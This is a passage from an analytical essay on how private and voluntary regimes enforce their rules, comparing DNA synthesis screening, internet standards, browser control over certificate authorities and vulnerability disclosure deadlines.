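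Screening involves an expert because a sequence's similarity to a dangerous one is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research group, explains that harmless organisms often carry genes very similar to those of dangerous ones. A system that compares orders only with a list of dangerous sequences therefore raises many false alarms. One common remedy is to flag an order only when its closest match in a large general database belongs to a regulated organism.

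Every customer gives a name, institution, shipping address, telephone number and email address, and the company checks the name against government lists. If someone orders a regulated sequence, the company also verifies the customer independently and asks what the DNA is for. Since 2017, members have promised to supply such sequences only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories. They keep their screening records for at least eight years so that investigators could trace an order.

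American suppliers can report suspicious orders to the FBI, but many countries have no suitable authority to receive such reports, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

### What a member risks by ignoring the rules

A company must show that it can screen before it may join the IGSC. After joining, it commits to following the protocol, but according to EBRC, nobody tests it again.

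The entrance test was not demanding either. *Workshop Report* (Beal, Carter and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of test sequences that the consortium used for new members. One was a small set of controlled sequences, and the other had 1,000 sequences, most of them uncontrolled. Neither was meant to be comprehensive, and both were "significantly out of date". An IGSC working group later took on the design of better tests and in 2024 became a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. By June 2026 it had published a roadmap but no test sets or standards.

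Neglect is not the only reason for the delay. People at the workshop worried that companies would tune their software to pass the test, or treat the minimum as enough. A shared answer key could also embarrass a company by marking as controlled a sequence it had shipped in good faith years earlier.

A member that relaxes its screening is unlikely to be caught, and the penalty is probably low too. None of the protocol's five parts is a sanction against members, so the only penalty left is expulsion, and an expelled supplier would lose little business unless customers insist on buying from members. A few customers might. A 2022 California law requires the California State University system to buy from suppliers with safeguards and to consider adopting the IGSC's criteria. A stricter bill, requiring every supplier operating in California to screen, passed both houses in 2021, but Governor Gavin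 Newsom vetoed it because he doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules suited an international problem.

### How much of the market the consortium covers

Estimates of the IGSC's share of DNA synthesis are usually about 80 per cent. In 2009 the trade magazine GEN reported that the consortium's five founders produced 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) put their share of the synthetic DNA market at 80 per cent, which is a bigger claim if that market includes oligonucleotides. By 2022 the IGSC had 23 members, and EBRC relayed the consortium's suggestion that these members had about 80 per cent of the world's synthesis capacity. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts the consortium's share at "roughly 80% of the industry", and Loke attributed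 the same share to just four companies.

The figure did not change while membership more than quadrupled and what it measured kept changing. It seems to come largely from the industry itself, and EBRC adds that the true shares of screened and unscreened DNA are unknown. The figure probably means that members make most of the world's synthetic genes, but I would not use it to claim more than that.

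Screening looks much less common when measured by companies rather than sales. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers of all kinds have screening that can be identified from public information, though others may screen without advertising it. The figures for companies and sales can both be right, because a few large firms make most of the DNA. But a customer with bad intentions needs only one supplier, so the number of companies that don't screen matters more than their share of sales.

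IFP argues that one careless supplier does not undo everyone else's work, because buyers who cannot tell which companies screen risk being refused and reported to the police with each order. IFP's model suggests that screening achieves almost nothing when only a few companies do it, but becomes rapidly more effective once more than 50 or 60 per cent do. Its target for 2030 is that over 80 per cent of companies screen and 90 per cent recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of companies screened and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who knew which companies did not screen could simply order from one of them, which is why IFP opposes publishing lists of those that do.

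### Who pays for screening

Comparing sequences is now cheap, and free software can do it. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost of a human check at $14.04 per customer, compared with $1.18 with help from AI. Flagged orders also take longer. As DNA gets cheaper, screening costs become a larger part of the price.

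Zakaria and colleagues describe the result as a free-rider problem. A company that skips the checks can charge less, deliver sooner and attract customers who don't want to be questioned. A company that refuses an order loses the sale and may not stop the customer from getting the DNA, because the customer can try another supplier.

A British analysis that IFP cites estimates that mandatory screening would bring society £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by preventing pandemics. The supplier pays much of the cost but receives very little of the benefit. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a manager who looks only at the past will see a cost and no benefit. A company outside the consortium gains a modest amount every day by not screening, and its expected penalty is close to zero.

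The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) tries to lower the cost of screening. It grew out of a 2020 call by NTI and the World Economic Forum for a common screening system. It opened in Switzerland in 2024, partly so that no single country would seem to own it. IBBIS offers free, open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism, runs a group on shared standards, and maps the world's DNA suppliers. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers told IBBIS that the suppliers they used did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

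The Common Mechanism helps small companies that would screen if they knew where to start, but it doesn't increase the penalty for companies that would rather not screen. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a 2024 paper about the mechanism, concluded that suppliers would need further incentives, particularly outside the United States.

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so there may be no supplier to check each sequence. EBRC found in 2022 that no law required these machines to have built-in screening and that no model on the market had it. The funder Sentinel Bio still regards this as a neglected problem. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

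### What the tests found

In May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported the most contested test, in which they ordered DNA under FBI supervision. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped DNA that could have helped someone recreate the 1918 influenza virus, which American law controls. Zakaria and colleagues count 12 of the sample's 13 IGSC members among the 36, which leaves 24 of the 25 non-members. Membership therefore made almost no difference in this test.

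The IGSC called the study misleading. It said that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that its members had checked the sequences and the customer correctly. Zakaria and colleagues, however, describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory.

This disagreement greatly affects what the result shows. If the buyer looked like a well-known MIT laboratory, shipping may have been reasonable, and the result is weak evidence of whether a stranger could get the DNA. If the buyer looked like an organisation without a laboratory, the customer checks failed. In either case, the consortium's defence is awkward because it amounts to saying that members followed the protocol and still shipped the DNA. As with the treaties that Downs and colleagues studied, good compliance may mean only that the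 rule requires little. IFP accepts that the method is open to debate but reports that several unpublished studies, done with industry and government, also found screening inadequate. These studies make it harder to dismiss the 2024 result as a quirk of one experiment, though readers cannot check them.

The second test ended better than the first. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers, with colleagues from synthesis companies, screening firms and IBBIS, reported in *Science* that some screening tools missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The team helped develop a software patch, which flagged 97 per cent of the dangerous sequences in a follow-up trial. Later tests found that performance still varied between tools. However, Beal and colleagues caution that in tests of this kind, a sequence that gets past the software will not necessarily work.

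The industry fixed this flaw quickly because its members had no reason to resist. A supplier loses few sales by using a better detector, provided it does not raise many more false alarms. But stricter questions for customers also slow down honest orders, and the only company asking them may lose business to its competitors.

### From advice to a condition of funding

In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended common mandatory standards and said federal money should go only to research that used compliant suppliers. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead because they could revise it as the science changed and would not have to create a regulator.

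The guidance, issued in 2010, recommended that suppliers of double-stranded DNA check their customers and look for regulated pathogens and toxins in stretches as short as 200 letters. Some people in the industry considered this weaker than what companies were already doing. A 2023 revision, still voluntary, lowered the length to 50 letters, covered other forms of DNA and RNA, and added advice for customers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines.

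In 2024 the White House made the advice a condition of federal life sciences funding, much as NIH had done with the Asilomar recommendations. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the planned start of the first stage. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

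They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which guidance still applied. A funding condition is a stronger incentive than a consortium's disapproval, but a new president can quickly remove it. Suppliers who had spent money on complying got nothing in return.

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. It corrects the main weakness of the IGSC's system, the lack of repeated outside checks. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written for research institutions, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening systems rather than rely on suppliers' own declarations that they comply. Suppliers must put every order of 50 or more letters through a verified system, confirm who the customer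 is, report flagged orders to the federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run adversarial tests on the systems and the suppliers.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violating the policy can mean immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. One researcher's breach can count against the whole university, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy. This puts indirect pressure on suppliers, which lose those customers if they don't qualify.

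The rule can also affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide. China has no national screening rules, but BGI and other large Chinese suppliers have joined the IGSC. Access to American customers gives them another reason to screen.

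But the policy has gaps. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal money. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified, but older machines are exempt. 王 (2026) notes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on American experts' reactions, that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old machines, and that NIST received no matching funds for its new work. Without inspectors, verification could end up close to self-attestation again.

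There is also a conflict with IFP's advice. The government will publish a list of approved suppliers, because researchers have to know where they may buy. The same list helps a malicious buyer guess which companies to try instead. This would matter less if every supplier had to screen, and several governments are considering that:

| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Enforcement | Status in late 2026 |
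|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers | Loss of funding, NIST tests | Issued, full force in October 2027 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | All suppliers selling to US customers | Audits and adversarial tests | Before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU | Audits, fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 |
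| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | None | In use |

AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes the American bill, which senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two. Britain's government has also named mandatory screening a priority.

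### Why the industry asked for a law

In June 2026, leaders of American DNA synthesis companies signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record keeping mandatory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

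The companies that formed the first consortium in 2006 already wanted sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong. They feared bad laws, such as a 2004 act that made it a serious crime to synthesise smallpox virus without permission and defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the vaccine strain. Suppliers worried that an ordinary order might make them accomplices. They wrote their own protocol partly to show legislators what a workable rule looked like.

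More than sixteen years of running the protocol also gave companies a commercial reason to want a law. Companies that screen have repeatedly asked governments to put everyone under the same obligation, because they bear costs that some competitors avoid. The IGSC can do nothing about a competitor that never joined, but a law can, at least in the markets where it applies. A law could also give suppliers some protection from liability if someone misused their DNA, because they could show that they had followed an official standard. An attack using DNA from any one supplier would also hurt all the others.

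A less flattering explanation is that large companies like rules that small ones struggle to afford. Mehta and Hopkins warn of this, and the worry is reasonable for audits and customer checks. But it seems unlikely to be the main motive, because free software and cheaper checks have made basic screening less expensive, and the proposals would subject large companies to outside tests they have never had to pass. How much a small supplier pays will depend on the details of the rules, which large companies will no doubt try to influence.

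These companies lobbied for legislation, whereas the molecular biologists of the 1970s lobbied against it, probably because the companies that screen DNA orders compete with suppliers that don't. Biologists who followed the NIH guidelines had few unregulated academic rivals at home, since the NIH funded nearly all of them, and a law threatened only to make the rules more rigid.

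## When are internet standards obeyed?

Like the DNA suppliers' consortium, internet engineers have no power over outsiders, yet almost every phone and computer follows their main rules. They have also written rules that much of the internet does not follow.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes the rules for moving data between computers. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes many of the rules for web pages. Companies pay to join W3C, but it develops its drafts in public. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list and object to a draft. IETF chairs settle disputes by looking for "rough consensus and running code" rather than counting votes. *On Consensus* (Resnick, 2014) discusses this phrase, which comes from the internet pioneer David Clark in 1992. Rough consensus means that the group has dealt with the serious technical objections, even if some people still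 dislike the result, so five people with a good objection can hold up a draft that a hundred others support. Running code means that somebody has built a working version.

The IETF does nothing to make anyone comply with the standards it publishes. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) explains that a standard only describes how to do something if you want to do it. According to *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024), IETF regulars use that phrase to answer newcomers who expect firms to be punished for breaking the rules.

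Firms comply because their products would not work otherwise. If a company released a browser with its own private version of HTTP, the protocol for requesting web pages, the browser could not load existing websites. In the terms of the first section, the chance of detection is 1, because the breach makes the product fail. The penalty is that customers cannot reach the people or sites they want. Nobody has to inspect, complain or vote. The penalty also applies to firms that have never sent anyone to an IETF meeting.

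This incentive to follow a standard exists only after many others have adopted it. For every success like HTTP, Nottingham counts hundreds of specifications that never caught on, and considers this healthy because a bad standard can fail without doing much damage. The incentive also covers only what other equipment needs in order to connect, so a product can connect and still harm other people.

### Forged addresses

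Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and recipient. Routers usually check only the recipient's address, so an attacker can put a victim's address in place of the sender's. The attacker then sends short requests to thousands of servers, which send much longer replies to the victim. *Your Router is My Prober* (2022) cites a 2020 attack of this type on Amazon's cloud service that reached 2.3 terabits per second, a record at the time.

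The network where the packets start is in the best position to prevent this. Its operator knows which addresses its customers use, so it can discard outgoing packets with any other source address. The IETF recommended this filtering in 2000 in BCP 38 (BCP stands for "best current practice").

Network operators pay to filter out packets with forged source addresses, but the rest of the internet gets the benefit, as Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAVing the Internet*. A network that filters is still just as exposed to attacks from networks that don't, and a badly configured filter can cut off a paying customer. Compatibility gives operators no reason to filter either, since packets with forged addresses travel as well as those with real ones.

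Volunteers measure adoption by running Spoofer, a program that tries to send forged packets out of their network. *Network hygiene, incentives, and regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 let such packets out, although the volunteers' networks are not a random sample. This could be seen as a fairly good result for advice that carries no penalty, but attackers need only find the networks that don't check, like people who want to buy dangerous DNA and look for a seller that doesn't screen orders.

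Telling operators that their networks let forged packets out has not helped much. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways of notifying them in a randomised trial, and none significantly increased filtering compared with a control group. Networks that have joined MANRS, a voluntary programme that requires filtering, do better at filtering outgoing packets, according to *Source Address Validation* (2023). This may be partly because careful operators are more likely to join.

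Even a rule that is in a firm's own interest can go unused if nobody there has the job of applying it. For example, a network can filter incoming packets whose forged source addresses make them appear to come from inside it. Operators should be keener to do this than to filter outgoing packets, because it protects their own network. Yet Luckie and colleagues found that at least two-thirds of tested networks did not. Operators have heard more about forged outgoing packets because these cause the famous attacks, and many may never have thought about incoming ones.

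More recently, *Martians Among Us* (2025) found, across 84 sets of measurements, that a rising share of networks passed on packets whose sender's address should never appear on the public internet, such as the private addresses that home routers give to laptops. These packets should be among the easiest to filter. Many of them probably come from sloppy configuration, not attacks, but BCP 38 was supposed to stop both.

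### Do Not Track

W3C had even less success with a rule that would have cost firms money. In 2011 it set up a group to standardise Do Not Track, a signal that a browser sends with each request to tell the website that the user does not want to be tracked. By the end of 2012 all the major browsers offered it. If a website ignored the signal, the page and its advertisements still loaded, and the user could not tell. Websites therefore risked almost nothing by ignoring it, and would have had to give up data that advertisers paid for if they obeyed.

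At a White House event in February 2012, the American advertising industry promised to honour the Do Not Track signal in a limited way. Microsoft then announced that its next browser would send the signal unless the user switched it off. Advertisers replied that a default setting did not express a user's choice, and refused to honour it. The W3C group spent years arguing about what counted as tracking, and the main American advertising alliance walked out in 2013. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards, partly because trackers could use it to help tell users apart.

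Do Not Track's successor, Global Privacy Control, is a very similar signal, but California requires businesses to treat it as a legal request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included a charge of ignoring the signal. Websites now have a reason to respond to it, at least for Californians.

### Refusing to design for wiretaps

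A 1994 American law required telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them. As calls began to move to the internet, engineers asked whether the IETF should design its protocols for wiretapping too. In May 2000, the IETF decided in RFC 2804 that it would not. It reasoned that no single design could satisfy every country's wiretapping laws, and that adding access for the police would make protocols more complicated and could let in intruders. It took no position on whether wiretapping was right, but asked anyone who built such a feature to publish how it worked.

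The IETF could refuse to work on wiretapping, but governments and manufacturers found others to do the work, and wiretapping went ahead. Cisco, a large maker of routers, published its own design in 2004. European and American telecoms standards bodies wrote the specifications that the IETF would not, and in 2005 American regulators extended the 1994 law to broadband providers.

The refusal helped keep wiretapping features out of the common protocols. In 2017 and 2018, while the IETF was revising TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, some companies asked for a way to read encrypted traffic inside their own data centres. Opponents cited RFC 2804, and the proposal never reached rough consensus. ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant with the feature later in 2018. Companies could therefore still get the feature, but they had to install it deliberately because it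 was not part of standard TLS. The worry that wiretapping features would weaken security also gained support in 2024, when American officials reported that Chinese hackers had copied information about court-ordered surveillance from telephone companies.

### Who vouches for a website

TLS keeps eavesdroppers from reading a conversation but doesn't by itself show who is at the other end. Someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi could pretend to be your bank and still encrypt everything.

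To prevent this, a website presents a certificate, a small file that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to post a certain code on the site. Each browser comes with a list of authorities that its maker trusts. If a certificate comes from anyone else, the browser shows a full-page warning.

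An authority on that list can generally vouch for any website in the world. A bank that chooses an excellent authority can still be at risk, because a criminal can trick or break into the worst one on the list. Authorities also have a conflict of interest, because website owners pay them and want certificates quickly and with little fuss, while the visitors harmed by a bad certificate pay them nothing. BCP 38 has the same problem, but no one stands between a careless network and the rest of the internet the way browser makers stand between an authority and the public. Browser makers also have a reason to protect their users.

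Certificate authorities and browser makers meet in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group that writes the Baseline Requirements. These rules set out how to check an applicant and what a certificate must contain. They also require an authority to revoke a faulty certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. The Forum can't punish anyone, but the rules bind because browser makers require authorities to follow them to stay on their lists of trusted authorities.

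### How breaches come to light

Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates unless they are recorded in public logs. The authority that issues a certificate submits it to the logs and receives a signed timestamp, which the browser checks. Anyone can search the logs and nobody can edit them without being detected, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never requested. If an authority tries to hide a certificate by leaving it out of the logs, Chrome rejects it, which gives this safety rule the same automatic enforcement that makes HTTP work.

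The logs show what an authority issued but not how carefully it checked the applicant, so browser makers rely on yearly reports from outside auditors to judge that. Audits alone are a weak safeguard, since DigiNotar, the first of the cases below, had passed its audits.

When an authority makes a mistake, it has to publish an incident report on a public website run by Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The report must give a timeline, the cause and the remedy, and Mozilla's staff, competitors and unpaid enthusiasts can all question it. Few industries require their members to disclose this much in front of competitors. In a typical report from March 2024, *Entrust*, van Brouwershaven (2024) wrote that his company had left a required link out of some certificates and then missed the five-day deadline for revoking them.

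The last step is distrust, in which a browser maker stops accepting an authority's certificates.

### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation of the case, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates, but there may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with the records. Someone used one for Google's websites to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

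DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and did not tell the browser makers. The break-in became known on 28 August, when the rogue Google certificate surfaced. Within days the main browser makers had removed DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) lists DigiNotar's silence, the unknown extent of the break-in, and the actual attacks as the three reasons for the removal. One of the rogue certificates was for Mozilla's own website. Earlier that year, intruders had also obtained certificates from Comodo, a much larger authority, which reported them at once and stayed on the list. Some readers suspected that Comodo was too big to remove. Others replied that punishing a firm for an honest report would teach other firms to hide their mistakes. The insulin researchers' breach raised the same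 problem in 1977, when news of it could have led to a harsher law for the whole field. Browser makers reduced the problem by treating concealment as worse than error.

The question of size came up again with Symantec, whose brands had about 14 per cent of the market according to iTnews' *Symantec sells TLS cert business to DigiCert*. In January 2017 a researcher searched the public logs and posted a list of suspicious Symantec certificates. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision, and had known for some time that their security was poor.

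This time the browser makers moved slowly. Böck (2017) noted in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert* that Google's final plan was much milder than its first proposal. Chrome stopped accepting the older certificates in April 2018 and began to reject the rest that October, 21 months after the first report. Sudden distrust would have put warnings on a large number of innocent websites, and many users would have blamed Chrome. Symantec used the time to sell the business to DigiCert, which would pay about $950 million and give Symantec roughly 30 per cent of the combined company (Symantec, 2017). Symantec lost its place in the industry, but the sale preserved some of the business's value for its shareholders.

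Entrust's mistakes were much less dangerous. Many were clerical, such as a wrong state or province in a certificate, and Mozilla said in a May 2024 letter that the latest ones had started out relatively minor. They became serious because of how Entrust responded. It knowingly kept issuing faulty certificates for a time and revoked them late, although it had promised in 2020, after similar incidents, to meet the deadlines.

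Entrust delayed mostly for commercial reasons. A company that installs certificates by hand on thousands of machines does not want to replace them at five days' notice. In one earlier incident, eight customers objected, some because they allowed no changes to their systems at the end of the year. Entrust could please its customers by waiting, and any single delay was unlikely to do it much harm. But browser makers judge an authority on its record, so each delay added a little to the penalty they eventually imposed all at once.

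Mozilla asked Entrust for a full report by 7 June, and readers of Mozilla's mailing list criticized the document in detail. They showed that the new improvement plan nearly repeated promises Entrust had made in 2020. On 27 June, the Chrome team cited six years of compliance failures and announced that it would stop trusting new Entrust certificates (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). It later set the start date at 12 November. At the end of July, Mozilla announced that it would do the same from the end of November (Wilson, *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, 2024). Entrust arranged to sell certificates issued by another authority, and in January 2025 it announced the sale of its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo (Entrust, 2025).

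Existing Entrust certificates went on working until they expired. Browser makers could allow this partly because of the logs. An authority facing a cut-off date might backdate its certificates, as some had done in the past, so Chrome went by the date on the log's timestamp. According to *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024), Chrome had first used this method on a small European authority earlier in 2024.

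A consortium may hesitate to expel a member if that would hurt bystanders. Browser makers can now end a careless certificate authority's business without breaking its customers' websites, which makes their threat to do so more believable.

### From 398 days to 47

A certificate is valid until it expires or the authority revokes it. Authorities are supposed to revoke faulty certificates within days, but they are often late, and browsers don't reliably check for revocation because checking slows them down. Expiry dates work much better, since the browser only has to check the date. Browser makers have therefore long wanted certificates to expire sooner, while many authorities resisted because their customers would have to renew more often.

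The Forum has voted on this several times. A proposal passes only if two-thirds of the authorities and more than half of the browser side support it, leaving out abstentions. Three of the votes show how the authorities' position changed:

| Year | Proposed maximum lifetime | Authorities | Browser side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 398 days | 1 for, 24 against | 2 for, 2 against | Failed |
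| 2019 | 398 days | 11 for, 20 against | 7 for, 0 against | Failed |
| 2025 | 47 days from 2029 | 25 for, 0 against | 4 for, 0 against | Passed |

Apple forced the change after the authorities blocked it in the second vote. Five months later, in February 2020, it announced that Safari would reject any certificate issued from September 2020 with a lifetime of more than 398 days, as Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) reports. Authorities could not sell certificates that failed on every iPhone, so they complied, though some complained about the procedure. In CA/Browser Forum's *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020), an email discussion, one member asked Apple to put the limit in its published policy, since people might otherwise wonder whether an email was an official company position. The Forum added the limit to its own rules that summer.

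Apple also proposed the 47-day limit, with support from Google, Mozilla and Sectigo. In April 2025 no authority voted against it, and five abstained. The authorities had learned that voting no was pointless, which probably had some influence. But automatic renewal had also become much more common, which made short lifetimes less of a burden, and some authorities sell software to manage renewals. The Japanese firm SECOM, which abstained, said that it supported shorter lifetimes in the long term, in a statement quoted in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*.

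The maximum validity period for website certificates fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029, according to PKI Solutions' *CA/Browser Forum Certificate Validity Updates 2025* (2025). Stanford University describes the 200-day limit to its staff as a recommendation, but warns that most major browsers will flag a website as insecure if its certificate exceeds the limit.

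Shorter time limits reduce how long a mistaken domain check can do harm. After an authority checks who controls a domain, it may reuse the result for a limited time. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) notes that an authority could at the time reuse a check for up to 825 days and issue a certificate that lasted another 825, so a mistake could do harm for 1,650 days, or about four and a half years. Under CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the limits will be 10 days for reusing a domain check and 47 for the certificate, a total of 57 days. This limit holds even if the authority never admits the mistake, because the browser enforces the expiry date.

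### Rule by browser companies

Few private regimes can punish as severely as the one that governs web certificates. Outsiders can find many breaches without the offender's help, and a handful of browser makers can destroy a certificate authority's business. DNA suppliers face neither kind of pressure. It is much less clear who could fill the browser makers' role for frontier AI.

An obvious complaint is that so few companies hold so much power. When Mozilla removed DigiNotar, a reader named Ken Dawber objected that it had acted as "judge, jury and executioner", without a fair trial and at the expense of innocent customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox. He said the decision affected only Firefox users, who could choose another browser if they disagreed, and that keeping DigiNotar would have endangered far more people than removing it.

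The argument about danger was strong in DigiNotar's case, since nobody knew how many rogue certificates existed. The argument about choice is weaker, especially for Chrome, which has well over half of the browser market. A shop can't tell most of its customers to change browsers, so it will change its certificate authority instead. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it may benefit when a competitor loses trust. Entrust's offences were mild enough that a suspicious person might wonder whether this influenced Google's decision.

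There is a better defence of browser makers' power over certificate authorities than the one Veditz gave. The rules and the evidence against Entrust were public, and Mozilla, which has no certificate business, reached the same decision as Google after examining Entrust's plan. A browser maker that removed a sound authority would also annoy its users with needless warnings. The most likely alternative, leaving the authorities to discipline themselves, looks worse, because they voted 20 to 11 against a safety measure they later accepted with no votes against. But Dawber was right that authorities have no independent body to appeal to.

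Governments have also challenged the browser makers. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government certificate that would have let it read their encrypted traffic, and Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked it. After sanctions cut Russian websites off from many foreign certificate authorities in 2022, Russia created its own certificate authority. Chrome and Firefox do not trust it, but the browser made by the Russian company Yandex does. A country with a large domestic browser can therefore partly escape the browser makers' rules.

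The European Union has used law instead. A 2024 regulation requires browser makers to recognise certain certificates from authorities approved by European governments. Hundreds of security researchers warned that this could force browsers to keep trusting an authority they would otherwise remove. The final text lets a browser maker take precautions when it has well-founded security concerns, but it must report them to the authorities' official supervisor, which investigates and can ask for the precautions to be lifted. That gives an authority something like the outside judge that Dawber wanted, but it slows down the browser makers, who removed DigiNotar within days.

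## Do vulnerability disclosure deadlines hold?

Browser makers can punish a certificate authority because they control a list it needs to be on, but a researcher who finds a security flaw in someone else's software can only choose whom to tell about it. The researcher can report the flaw privately to the software's maker (the vendor) and wait for an update that fixes it (a patch), tell the public, or sell the flaw to someone who will use it to break into computers.

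In the early 1990s, many people reported flaws to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US government had set up after a worm disrupted the internet in 1988. CERT/CC told the vendor and published nothing until a patch was ready. Some vendors took years, since a flaw that customers did not know about cost them nothing. From 1993, researchers who had lost patience posted flaws to a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with code that exploited them. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw and that only embarrassment made vendors act. Vendors objected that the list enabled attacks by people who could never have found the flaws themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called publishing flaws in this way "information anarchy".

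Disclosure deadlines were a compromise. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available, with exceptions for unusual cases. Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. The team gave vendors 90 days before it published a flaw, or seven if attackers were already using it.

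### Publication as the penalty

Project Zero has no authority over Apple or Microsoft, and neither company has to join or sign anything. With each report, Google Project Zero (2019) sends the vendor a standard notice of the deadline. If no fix is available by then, "this bug report will become public at the deadline".

In the first section's terms, the chance of detecting a missed deadline is close to 1, because the finder knows the date and can check whether a patch exists. The penalty is that customers get angry and may be attacked. Much of it falls on users, who did nothing wrong, so vendors might reasonably doubt that a responsible finder would publish the flaw. Project Zero settled that doubt early, in January 2015, when it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A month later it added a 14-day grace period for vendors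 whose patch was nearly ready.

By Project Zero's own count, vendors fixed 97.5 per cent of the flaws it reported between February 2015 and July 2019 within the deadline or the grace period. Their average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. These figures have no control group, and vendors may simply have become better at patching everything, but independent evidence also suggests that disclosure speeds up patching. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied flaws recorded by CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus, and reported in 2010 that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They measured the effect of publishing rather than of threatening to publish. Still, if vendors hurry once a flaw is public, publicity must hurt them, which is why the threat of it works.

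Changing the details of the deadline has had less effect. In 2020 Project Zero tried waiting the full 90 days before publishing, even if a vendor patched sooner, to give vendors time for thorough fixes and users time to install them. It saw no significant change in how fast vendors patched. Willis (2021) announced a new arrangement, "90+30", which gave a vendor that met the deadline another 30 days before Project Zero released the technical details.

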